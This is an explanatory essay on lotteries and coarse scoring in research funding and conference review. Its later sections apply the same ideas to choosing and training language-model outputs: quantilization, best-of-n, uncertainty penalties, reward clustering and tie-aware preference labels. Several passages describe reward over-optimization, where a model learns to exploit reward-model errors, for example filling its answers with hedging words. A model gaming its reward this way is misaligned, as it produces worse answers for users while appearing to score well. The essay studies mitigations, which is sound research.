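| Proposal | Estimated quality | Interval | Top three | Draw above 55 | Swiss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 65–73 | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 63 | 59–67 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
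| C | 60 | 56–64 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| D | 59 | 55–63 | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| E | 57 | 53–61 | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| F | 48 | 44–52 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average estimate of the winners | | | 64.0 | 61.6 | 62.8 |

Five proposals clear the threshold of 55, so each has a three-in-five chance of receiving a grant. Under the Swiss rule, the funding line is C's estimate of 60. A receives a grant and F is rejected without a lottery, while the other four enter a lottery for the remaining two grants.

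The threshold draw can reject A and fund E, even though A's whole interval lies above E's. Goldberg and colleagues think neither funders nor applicants would accept that. This outcome can't happen under the Swiss rule, because two intervals that both contain the funding line must overlap.

The two rules also differ in the share of applicants who enter the draw. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss rule to 353 Swiss proposals from 2020, only 3.7%, or about 13, entered the draw, and about 7 of those won. At the British Academy, around 60% of applicants enter the draw.

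### Where funders stand

The British Academy began drawing lots for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000 each, in 2022. Its Fellows check every application against a quality threshold, and a draw picks the winners from those that meet it. The Academy announced in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) that the trial would continue until 2028. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%.

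Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has been less enthusiastic. One of its councils, the Natural Environment Research Council, introduced a draw in 2023 for proposals just below its highest rating. After running simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit concluded in *A year in metascience (2025)* that there was too little evidence to call partial randomization a highly effective tool. In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures to speed up grant assessment, including AI-assisted assessment and limits on applications. A lottery was not among them, according to Salmon's *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026).

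Nobody has shown that research funded by lottery turns out better or worse than research funded by ranking. The British Academy says three years was too short to find out, because its grants last up to two years. A randomized trial could compare the two methods directly, but *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach, Hind and colleagues, 2023) warns that the number of applications needed makes such trials more expensive and less practical than they look.

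### Whether a draw finds better work

Goldberg and colleagues prove that a lottery cannot improve the expected result if the funder has a probability model of how scores relate to quality. Once the scores are in, every possible list of winners has an expected value under the model. A lottery picks one of these lists at random, so its expected value is an average of theirs and can't exceed that of the list with the highest expected value.

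The proof holds for very noisy scores and for any way of valuing a list of winners by their true quality. For example, even if a funder cares only about rare breakthroughs, a fixed choice could serve that aim at least as well as a draw. If two proposals have the same expected value, drawing lots between them is as good as choosing either one.

The loss from a draw may be small. Goldberg and colleagues simulated 350 proposals, each scored by several of ten reviewers, with enough money to fund a third of them. The Swiss rule found about as many of the truly best proposals as a fixed choice based on the same statistical model. But the settings imply a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.76, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 in the Norwegian grant data, so the simulation is weak evidence of how much a draw loses when reviewers are as noisy as real ones.

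### Protecting against the worst case

Goldberg and colleagues argue for choosing at random when a funder does not trust any probability model. They point out that models of reviewer error have often worked badly in practice, and that funders can't check them because they rarely learn a proposal's true quality. Such a funder might say only that a proposal's quality lies in an interval, perhaps between its lowest and highest scores. When two proposals' intervals overlap, either proposal could be better.

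Their method, MERIT, chooses each proposal's probability of funding, p, to

maximize the smallest possible value of Σpᵢ over the true top k

where "smallest possible" covers every ranking that the intervals allow. The sum is the expected number of truly top proposals that the funder selects, so MERIT makes the worst case as good as it can be.

In the six-proposal example, A must be in the true top three and F can't be. Any two of B, C, D and E could fill the other places. A funder who picks B and C might be wrong about both, leaving only A correct, and the same is true of any other pair. If the funder instead gives each of the four a 50% chance of being picked, an average of two of the three choices will be correct, whichever ranking is true. Randomness helps because no ranking makes every possible draw a bad one. The guarantee is only for the average, so a single draw could still pick the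 wrong pair.

MERIT and the Swiss rule give the same answer in this example, but not always. On data from NeurIPS, ICLR and the Swiss foundation, MERIT's guaranteed share of the top proposals was up to 0.19 higher than the Swiss rule's, as expected, since MERIT maximizes this share.

Planning for the worst case may be a mistake. B has the better estimate, yet MERIT gives as much weight to the possibility that E beats B as to the possibility that B beats E. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant, one with an interval from 0 to 1 and the other with an interval from 0.1 to 0.2. Most people would bet on the first, but MERIT gives each an equal chance. Goldberg and colleagues accept that a funder with a trustworthy model may do better by following it.

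The share of proposals that enter the draw also depends heavily on how wide the intervals are, and so on how the funder chooses to build them. With intervals from a statistical model of the Swiss data, MERIT put 3.4% of proposals into the draw. When the intervals allowed every missing review to take any score on the scale, the figure was 26.9%.

### How much one review can change

A common argument for lotteries is that tiny differences in score shouldn't decide who gets funded. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that existing lotteries, including their own, only partly achieve this. They simulated choosing a tenth of the accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025 for oral presentations. Under both MERIT and the Swiss rule, changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They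 report jumps of this size in Swiss grant data too. These are the largest effects they found after trying every possible one-point change, so a typical change would matter less.

The jumps occur at the edges of the draw. Suppose one of E's three reviewers had scored it 4 points lower, about half a typical reviewer's error. E's interval would then end just below the funding line, and its chance under the Swiss rule would drop from 50% to zero. Ordinary ranking is even less stable, because a small change near the cut-off can move a proposal from certain rejection to certain funding.

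Their remedy, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance of funding rise steadily with the score:

chance = w × score + b, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

The funder picks the slope w and then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. With w at 0.1, the six proposals have chances of 100%, 82.5%, 52.5%, 42.5%, 22.5% and 0%. Lowering one of E's reviews by 4 points now reduces its chance from 22.5% to 12.5%. The winners' average estimate is 63.5, which is closer to the 64.0 from ranking than the average from either of the other draws. A flatter slope would make the result less sensitive to any one review but lower this average. Goldberg and colleagues prove that when a tenth of applicants win, no equally stable rule can reduce the worst-case loss by more than about 10%, unless the funder demands extreme stability.

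A gradual rule also better reflects how much information close scores carry. In the running example, a proposal whose three-reviewer average is 1 point higher than another's is truly better 55% of the time. With a gap of 3 points the figure is 65%, and with a gap of 10 it is 90%. There is no threshold at which scores suddenly become informative. Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, objects that if two applications differ by even 0.2 of a mark, there is probably some difference between them, and asks why one mark or ten should count if 0.2 doesn't. Coe is right that close scores carry some information, but that doesn't mean a funder should treat a 1-point gap like a 10-point gap.

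### Reviewers' and applicants' time

The proof about fixed choices compares only lists of winners, so it leaves out anything else a lottery changes, such as how long people spend writing and reviewing proposals.

Panels spend much of their time arguing about proposals near the cut-off, and a draw makes that unnecessary. Fang and Casadevall noted that NIH's review centre cost $110 million a year and held about 2,500 panel meetings, and they proposed ending the meetings where reviewers argue over rankings. Somebody still has to check every application against the threshold, and a lottery may attract more applications. Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose by about 70%, so total reviewing time fell only if each application now takes at least 41% less time to review. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, said that the trial had reduced the burden on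 reviewers, but gave no figures.

A funder can save more by holding the draw before the review. Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education has done this since 2023 in its Freiraum programme. Applicants send a summary of at most 1,500 characters, and a draw picks 500 applicants to write full proposals for peer review, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*. Luebber, Krach and colleagues estimate in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) that this costs 68% less than reviewing full proposals from everyone. About half of the applicants preferred this approach to the usual method. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has also used a draw among short expressions of interest in its last two rounds, according to the Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods*.

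Holding a lottery before review can produce winners as good as holding it afterward. Suppose 1,000 proposals compete for 100 grants in the running example. If the funder reviews them all and draws the winners from the best 200, their average quality is 57.2. If it draws 500 proposals at random, reviews those and funds the best 100, the average is also 57.2, because the winners again come from the top fifth of what reviewers read. The second method needs half as many reviews and half as many full proposals. If the funder used the saved reviews to give each of the 500 proposals six reviewers, the average would rise to 57.9. Reviewing all 1,000 with three reviewers each and funding the top 100 without a lottery would still do best, at 59.1.

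Funders can also save time without a lottery. The UK Metascience Unit tried having applicants review one another's proposals, which shortened the process by about three months.

Applicants may waste even more time than reviewers. If 100 people compete for 20 grants and each spends another week polishing a proposal, they use 100 weeks without adding a single grant. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Gross and Bergstrom, who modelled funding as an economic contest and argued that a partial lottery can reduce this over-preparation. In such a lottery, once a proposal is safely above the threshold, further polish doesn't improve its chances.

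But applicants still have a reason to polish their proposals until they are confident of passing the threshold, and a draw can attract new applicants. If the British Academy's applicants each spend as long as before, total writing time has gone up by 70%. Some of this effort may be useful, since writing a careful proposal can improve the research plan.

### Bias

Fang and Casadevall thought the main advantage of a lottery was fairness, because reviewers' prejudices couldn't affect the draw, but prejudice can still affect which applicants enter it. Suppose reviewers in the running example all mark down one small group of applicants by 3 points. If the funder takes the top 10% by score, members of this group succeed 4.8% of the time, compared with 10% for equally good applicants outside it. A draw for the same number of grants among the top 30% raises the group's success rate to 6.0%, which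 is fairer but leaves most of the gap.

The NERC results fit this pattern. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) compared about 600 applications under the new scheme with a similar number under the schemes it replaced. In both periods, men, white applicants and applicants who declared no disability had higher success rates. The gaps were smaller under the new scheme, but the changes could have been due to chance.

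Luck in the draw also explains part of the apparent improvement. The final gaps were about 2 percentage points for sex, 9 for ethnicity and 7 for disability, while a more typical draw would have left gaps of about 4, 12 and 8. Even a draw among all the fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps. The comparison is also weak because, as UKRI (2025) notes, NERC made many other changes at the same time.

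At the British Academy, the larger change was in who applied. Before the trial, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards. During the trial, they submitted 19% and won 17%. Both shares rose six points, so the group won more awards mainly because more of its members applied. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes and found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This suggests that the switch itself attracted them, though Emond works for the Academy. It may be the best evidence that lotteries increase diversity, but the increase has little to do with the draw being unbiased.

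Two German schemes report gains for women. At the Volkswagen Foundation, women submitted one in six approved proposals before the partial lottery and one in four afterwards. In the Freiraum programme, their chance of success rose by almost a quarter. Neither result comes from a trial with a control group. Freiraum had also used a first-come, first-served rule the year before, which favours people who can apply immediately, so the gain there might have come from dropping that rule rather than from the lottery.

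### Risky work and evidence about funding

When a proposal must satisfy every reviewer, safe projects may have an advantage over bold ones. The Volkswagen Foundation included a lottery in its "Experiment!" programme partly for this reason (Simon 2025, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*). Fang and Casadevall argued that because nobody can predict transformative discoveries, spreading money widely at random may produce more of them.

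A draw helps a risky proposal only if reviewers let it past the threshold, and a funder that wants risky work could reserve grants for it. The argument also depends on scores containing no information about breakthroughs, but NIH grants with the very best scores produced more of the most-cited papers. A lottery that ignored those scores would have lost some of that advantage. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that applicants might propose bolder projects if they knew that luck gave them a chance, but nobody has tested this.

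A lottery can also help researchers measure the effect of funding. Winners of ordinary competitions usually had better proposals than losers, so they might have succeeded without the money. In a fair draw, winners and losers differ only by chance, so a later difference between them is evidence of the funding's effect.

How useful this is depends on the size of the draw. The Swiss draw, with 13 proposals, is too small to show almost anything. In a round like the British Academy's latest, about 770 applications would pass the threshold, assuming the usual 60% pass rate. Comparing the 244 winners with the losers would then give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. That would show whether a £10,000 grant helps a researcher, but not whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel. To test the lottery against a panel, a funder could have reviewers score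 every application in the pool, hold the draw without looking at the scores, and later check whether the scores predicted success. This would be a small version of the test that Lindner and Nakamura wanted.

### Drawing among model outputs

The proof about fixed choices applies to language models too. A developer with a correct probability model of a reward model's errors should use the answer with the highest expected quality. Developers don't have a correct model of those errors, and searching hard for high scores can turn up answers that the reward model badly overrates, which is how over-optimization starts.

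Jessica Taylor proposed a safeguard called quantilization in *Quantilizers* (2016). The developer starts with a trusted distribution of outputs, such as what a language model normally writes, keeps the top fraction q by score, and picks one of these at random. This makes every surviving output 1/q times as likely as before and removes all the others. Therefore

chance of harm after selection ≤ chance of harm before selection ÷ q

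The same limit applies to the expected amount of harm. It holds even if no one knows which outputs are harmful or why the score is wrong.

Suppose 0.1% of a model's ordinary outputs are harmful. If we choose at random from the top-scoring 1% (q = 0.01), the chance of harm is at most 0.1% ÷ 0.01 = 10%. It reaches 10% only if all the harmful outputs score in the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the chance stays at 0.1%.

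| Method | Average percentile by score | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary output | 50 | 0.1% |
| Quantilization, q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 10% |
| Best of 100 | 99.0 | 9.5% |
| Best of 1,000 | 99.9 | 63% |
| Highest-scoring output of all | 100 | 100% |

Best-of-n has a limit too, since it can't make any output more than n times as likely. Best of 100 carries nearly the same maximum risk as quantilization with q = 0.01 and gets a slightly lower score, so quantilization is not much safer than best-of-n with a modest n. The greater danger comes from much harder searches, such as best of 1,000.

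The limit depends on the quality of the trusted distribution, and a 10% chance of a fabricated medical dose would be unacceptable. It also gives no protection if q is smaller than the share of outputs that the reward model misjudges. If a reward model swaps the best 1% of outputs with the worst 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always produces one of the worst, while one with q = 0.1 does so a tenth of the time.

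The same limit applies to good outputs. If a model writes a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, quantilization with q = 0.01 can produce it at most once in 10,000. The limit matters most when a few outputs are worth far more than the rest.

### Softer selection and unfamiliar outputs

A softened version of best-of-n also chooses at random, but accounts for the gaps between scores. It picks each of the n answers with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more random. Suppose four answers score 9.0, 8.8, 8.7 and 5.0. With T = 0.5, their chances of being picked are about 45%, 30%, 25% and 0.02%.

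This works well when small gaps in score are noise. It gives little protection against a large overestimate, because an overrated answer with a score of 14 would be chosen more than 99.9% of the time. Quantilization avoids that problem because it uses only rank. Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related formula as a funding lottery. At every level of stability, it lost more quality than the Clipped Linear Lottery, and it gave even the weakest applicants some chance of winning.

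Developers can instead leave out the randomness and lower the scores of answers that the reward model probably can't judge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on a language model's ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so its error serves as a warning. Their method, caution, picks the answer with the highest

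adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. They tested it on answers from a small Llama model to three sets of reasoning questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and "best n" means whichever n worked best.

| Questions | Reward only, best n | Reward only, n = 512 | Reward minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty only, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
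| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Ordinary best-of-n got worse with too many candidates, and its performance collapsed on BigBench-Hard. The penalty prevented much of this decline, even though the network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions.

On two of the three sets, however, the best method was to use the penalty alone, choosing the most ordinary-looking answer and ignoring the reward model's score. This suggests that the reward model was poor at these tasks and that the penalty helped mainly by avoiding bad answers. The tests graded answers only as right or wrong, so they don't show whether the penalty helps in choosing between two excellent ones.

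Caution might even make that choice worse, because an exceptional answer can be unusual too. Yu, Wu and Block likewise criticize an earlier method by Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025), which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the model's normal output, for penalizing all unusual answers, even those the reward model is unlikely to misjudge. They consider this too conservative. Caution is more selective, but it can't distinguish unusual answers that are wrong from those that are insightful.

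Choosing at random between two excellent answers adds no information about which is better, whereas another independent reviewer would add a little. If a developer labelled close pairs by tossing a coin, the reward model would learn to score the two answers about equally. That would be an improvement if the annotators' only consistent preference was for longer answers, but it would also remove any real difference in quality they had noticed from the labels.

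## Coarser scores and rewards

An evaluator who cannot tell which of two excellent items is better could give both the same score. A conference can encourage this by giving reviewers a scale with few levels, or it can collect fine scores and merge the close ones afterwards. A developer can also train a language model on a coarsened reward, which has few levels, so that answers with close scores get the same reward. Coarser scales usually make selection worse, but coarser rewards can improve training.

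### The reviewer's scale

ICLR moved from six rating levels to four for its 2027 conference. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating the conference and changing one setting at a time. In the simulation, the new scale lowered the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by 1.6 percentage points with 2027's number of reviews per paper, and by 2.2 points with the larger number from 2026. These figures include the effect of where the cut-offs between levels fell.

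The cut-offs matter because reviewers used the four levels unevenly. In the fitted model, about 57% of ratings are a 2 and fewer than 2% are a 4. This is partly why 21% of papers tied at the acceptance line, where the simulation chose among them at random. Any acceptance rate from about 17% to 38% would have put the line at the same average rating.

Combining coarse scores more carefully recovers almost none of the loss. When Arbuzov and colleagues ranked papers by the model's best estimate of their quality instead of by average rating, the share of selected papers that belonged rose from 58.5% to 58.7%. Continuous scores would have raised it to 61.7%. If a reviewer slightly prefers one of two papers but rates both a 2, no analysis of the ratings can recover that preference.

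Even flawless reviewers could not use this scale to identify every paper that belongs on the list. They would give a 3 or a 4 to about 24% of papers, all of which belong. The conference would then have to fill the remaining 8% from the 57% of papers with a 2, and only one in seven of those choices would belong. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore put the ceiling for a conference with no reviewer error at 77.5%.

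The coarse scale also makes reviewers look more consistent than they are. At ICLR 2027, 24% of papers received the same rating from all their reviewers, compared with 6% in 2025, partly because papers had fewer reviews. Yet the correlation between two recorded ratings of the same paper fell from 0.19 to 0.16. ICLR had also used four levels in 2020, when reviewers agreed less than in any of the three previous years.

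Visscher and Yengo (2022), in *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy*, are less worried about coarse scales. They calculated that a recorded score has a correlation of 0.958 with the reviewer's underlying opinion on a five-level scale, and 0.987 on a ten-level scale. Coarse scoring affects the ranking of grants even less. By a similar calculation, ICLR's four levels give a correlation of about 0.90, and better-placed cut-offs would have given 0.94. A scale with five or more levels therefore loses little accuracy if reviewers use all of them.

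*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges' scores matched human scores better on a scale from 0 to 5 than on scales up to 10 or 100. But raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the result concerns the range of numbers and doesn't show how many levels a judge should have.

The passage study by Yu and colleagues gives some evidence for collecting fine scores and merging them later. The four small models agreed with people less on a four-level scale (kappas of 0.09 to 0.24) than on a yes-or-no one (0.16 to 0.42), partly because more levels leave more room to disagree. But when the researchers merged the four levels into two, the models overrated fewer passages than when they had answered yes or no directly. The merged scale counted "related" passages as not relevant, and the models may have drawn the line elsewhere when they had only two options.

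### Equal answers with unequal scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that reward models make too many distinctions. A reward model can rank good answers above bad ones and still give different scores to equally good answers, and a language model can learn to exploit those differences. They define two measures, with a tolerance ε below which a gap counts as a tie:

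discriminative ability = probability that r_A > r_B + ε, when A is better than B

specificity = probability that r_A and r_B differ by at most ε, when A and B are equally good

Most tests of reward models measure only discriminative ability, because they assume that one answer in each pair is better.

One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The candidate answers were six champions and two players who won no title there that year. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8. When gaps of up to 3 points were counted as ties, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt was 83.3%, but its specificity was only 25%.

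Their remedy, reward clustering, works on any neural reward model without retraining it:

1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one.
2. The reward model scores each answer four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units. The spread of these scores gives a rough standard deviation, σ, for the answer's reward.
3. For each pair of answers, a formula estimates the probability that their rewards really differ by less than a chosen amount, Δ.
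4. The algorithm groups answers into clusters in which every pair has a high enough probability (p*) of being that close.
5. Every answer in a cluster gets the same whole-number reward, with higher numbers for clusters with higher average scores.

The formula in step 3 treats each reward as a bell curve:

probability = Φ((Δ − d) ÷ s) − Φ((−Δ − d) ÷ s), where s = √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

Here d is the gap between the two scores, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* for each reward model with the help of 13 handwritten prompts. For Skywork V1 they used Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8.

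The table applies these settings to seven of the Wimbledon answers, assuming that dropout gives each score a standard deviation of 2 or less.

| Answer | Correct | Skywork V1 score | Reward after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 1 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 1 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | 1 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 0 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 0 |
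| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | 0 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | 0 |

The top three champions now tie, as they should. But the two men's doubles champions get the same reward as the wrong answers, so clustering removes the small errors but keeps the large one. It also discards the correct ranking of Cabal above both wrong answers.

Clustering did better than this on average. Viswanathan and colleagues tested it on the "Ties" part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where a prompt can have several correct answers and has at least three wrong ones. They counted all correct answers to a prompt as equally good.

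| Reward model | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| GRM | 41.4 | 78.5 | 97.0 | 82.6 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4 | 56.0 | 93.3 | 85.4 |

Simpler methods did worse than clustering. Splitting the answers at the median score gave a specificity of about 60 but cut discriminative ability to between 66 and 68, because half of the answers had to pass regardless of how many were correct. Clipping, which caps the most extreme 20% of rewards, rarely helped specificity. Averaging the four dropout scores didn't help either, so clustering helps by merging scores, not by averaging out noise.

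Clustering looks much worse on the benchmark's own measure of accuracy, where GRM fell from 83.3% to 35.3%. This measure is harsh, because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the whole prompt, but it shows how often clustering put right and wrong answers together.

Viswanathan and colleagues summarize the trade-off by averaging specificity and discriminative ability, which gives them equal weight. A developer should weight them by how often equal and unequal pairs occur. GRM's 37.1-point gain in specificity outweighs its 14.4-point loss in discriminative ability only if at least 28% of pairs are truly equal. For the other three reward models, the break-even share is between 15% and 29%.

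### Training on clustered rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested training with a bias they had deliberately introduced. In one preference data set, 80% of the pairs favored correct answers, and the other 20% favored hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" in equally correct answers. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

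With the raw reward, the model got better at following instructions and then worse again as it filled its answers with hedging. When asked to solve a riddle, it ended up putting "possibly" in nearly every sentence. With clustered rewards, it hedged much less and kept most of its gains in correctness.

Clipping worked well when 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging but very badly at 20%. A plausible reason is that clipping shrinks the largest gaps in reward, which mostly reflected correctness, and leaves the smaller gaps from hedging unchanged. Clustering does roughly the opposite, shrinking the small gaps and keeping the large ones.

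They then trained the same model with the four real reward models on 60,000 prompts, half of them from real conversations. They used two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, ran each setting three times, and tested the results on three benchmarks. In 10 of the 24 comparisons with raw rewards, the score improved by more than one standard deviation, and they report no significant losses. The table gives average scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the starting model scored 47.2.

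| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Clustering helped most where raw rewards had damaged the model. With ArmoRM, it prevented most of the damage but still left the model worse than before training. With the better reward models, clustering added a point or two at most.

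The 33.4 for Skywork V2 is low because one of the three runs went badly wrong, and the model answered the example questions in the prompt instead of the real one. The 18-point drop fails to reach significance only because the runs varied so much (standard deviation 28.3). Raw rewards caused the same failure in other runs, so clustering may not be to blame, but three runs are too few to show that clustering is safe.

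These experiments used one language model and one training algorithm, and clustering made training take about 15% longer. Because all three benchmarks check whether an answer is right or follows instructions, the experiments show that merging scores can keep a model from learning bad habits, but they don't test whether merging helps a model that already writes excellent answers.

### Ties in selection and in training

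Ties are a bigger problem for a conference than for a training run. Suppose answers are either good or bad, and good answers score higher on average by twice the standard deviation of the reward model's noise. The table compares raw scores with a single threshold halfway between the two averages, for pairs of one good and one bad answer.

| | Good answer ahead | Tie | Bad answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
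| Raw scores | 92.1% | 0% | 7.9% |
| One threshold | 70.8% | 26.7% | 2.5% |

A conference has to fill its places, so it must break the ties. If it does so by tossing a coin, it picks the good answer 84% of the time with the threshold, compared with 92% with raw scores. In training, a tie pushes the model in neither direction, and the threshold removes more than two-thirds of the pushes in the wrong direction. It also makes 73% of equally good pairs tie, whereas raw scores always favour one answer in each pair. If that preference is consistent, the model will learn it.

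A developer who merges scores after collecting them still has the originals, and can average several of them before merging or move the boundaries if training goes badly. ICLR can't do this because its reviewers never gave the finer ratings.

Merging is especially useful with GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of answers. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to recommend items, calculates the effect of this division for groups of eight answers. With rewards of 0 or 1, it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. With fractional rewards, a group that contains one item chosen by a single person out of 40 can produce as large an update as a group with an item that all 40 chose. Training with these fractional rewards broke down for one model but went well for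 another once the researchers controlled the length of its output, so the breakdown is not inevitable.

Developers can also leave out the division and keep the fine scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved the quality and variety of answers when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference when rewards were accurate and mostly zero. Leaving out the division reduces the effect of small score differences, while clustering removes some of those differences entirely.

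### Whether the best answers are equal

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality levels, partly because people can perceive only so many differences. If quality were continuous, no two answers would be exactly equal, and a reward model's accuracy would depend only on its discriminative ability. The assumption suits the Wimbledon question but is much less convincing for essays, research plans or programs. For example, two programs can look equally good to every reader even though one has a rare bug.

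If answers don't fall into separate levels of quality, merging scores may not remove even a small bias. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for length, and a developer rounds its scores to whole numbers. If scores are spread evenly, a long answer and an equally good short one get the same reward 80% of the time. In the other 20%, a rounding boundary falls between them and the long answer gets a full extra point, so the average advantage of length is still 0.2 points. Merging removes the bias only if the boundaries fall in gaps between groups of answers, where few scores lie. Clustering tends to find such gaps when they exist, so it should work best on questions with clearly right and wrong answers.

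Merging also hides real improvements. If all the answers to a prompt are in one cluster, they get the same reward, and the prompt contributes nothing to training.

This doesn't create a fixed ceiling, because the algorithm forms new clusters for each group of answers. A model can keep improving as long as it sometimes writes an answer that is clearly better than its others. But with Δ at 10, an improvement worth 3 points would usually earn no extra reward, even though ten such improvements would add up to 30 points. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that coarser rewards could lower a model's peak ability by slowing its learning.

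The loss could be large if a few outputs are worth far more than the rest, as in the heavy-tailed example used earlier.

### Labels that allow ties

Developers can also let annotators call a tie. The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that reward models trained with it often give tied pairs sizeable gaps in reward. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older formulas that reserve some probability for a tie. In the one by Rao and Kupper, a judge declares a winner only when the perceived difference is large enough:

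probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + k e^−(r_A − r_B))

When k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reward Lightning* uses k = 5, so two answers with equal rewards tie two-thirds of the time. When the rewards differ by 3, the better answer wins about 80% of the time, and most of the remaining comparisons are ties. Training on tied labels moves the two rewards closer together without forcing annotators to invent a preference.

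Human data with ties used to be scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had none and called it expensive to collect. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues used two public data sets in which annotators rated each pair from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their method learns the rewards together with the thresholds between these levels, so nobody has to decide in advance how large a gap "slightly better" represents.

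On one benchmark, a Llama reward model trained this way made 282 errors, compared with 433 for one trained on plain wins and losses. Its errors were also 87% smaller on average, but that figure is hard to interpret because reward models have no common unit. Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds during training, which could shrink all of the model's rewards along with its errors.

The best version of their method was also tested against three simpler ways of using the same ratings, and it had the highest average score in 7 of 12 comparisons across models, data sets and benchmarks. These tests compare reward models, so they don't show whether a language model trained on the new rewards would write better answers.

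Adding thresholds to a finished reward model worked less well than learning rewards and thresholds together. When Afsharrad and colleagues tried this with the three simpler methods, the best predicted an annotator's rating to within one level 48.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% for joint learning. Here too, information from the original judgment was hard to reconstruct later.

In Afsharrad and colleagues' framework, a zero, the label for a tie, can mean either that the annotator found two answers about equal or that they were unsure which was better. Training treats both cases as near-equality. This discards slight but real preferences along with biased ones, as labelling close pairs by coin toss does. A developer could keep the real preferences by asking annotators for a choice and a separate rating of how sure they are, though this would also keep the biased ones.

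### Yes-or-no criteria

A rubric makes the judgment of each criterion coarser, but the total score can still be fairly fine-grained. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on prompts with an average of about seven yes-or-no criteria each. On 81 test prompts, the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30. Once an answer meets every criterion, the reward cannot reflect further improvement, so a rubric gives less guidance as more answers get perfect scores.

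Two answers can also get the same total by meeting different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, try to separate such answers with a method from educational testing. They estimate how hard each criterion is and how well it distinguishes good answers from poor ones. The reward is the level of overall quality that best explains which criteria an answer met. The version they used separated 83.3% of tied pairs on one set of medical prompts, but only 39.3% on science prompts.

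On average over four data sets, models trained on these rewards met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than models trained on ordinary totals. On the hard criteria in two of the data sets, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these gains could be luck. The method also assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality. Still, the results suggest that some differences between tied answers are worth rewarding, at least when they come from specific criteria rather than small gaps in an overall score.

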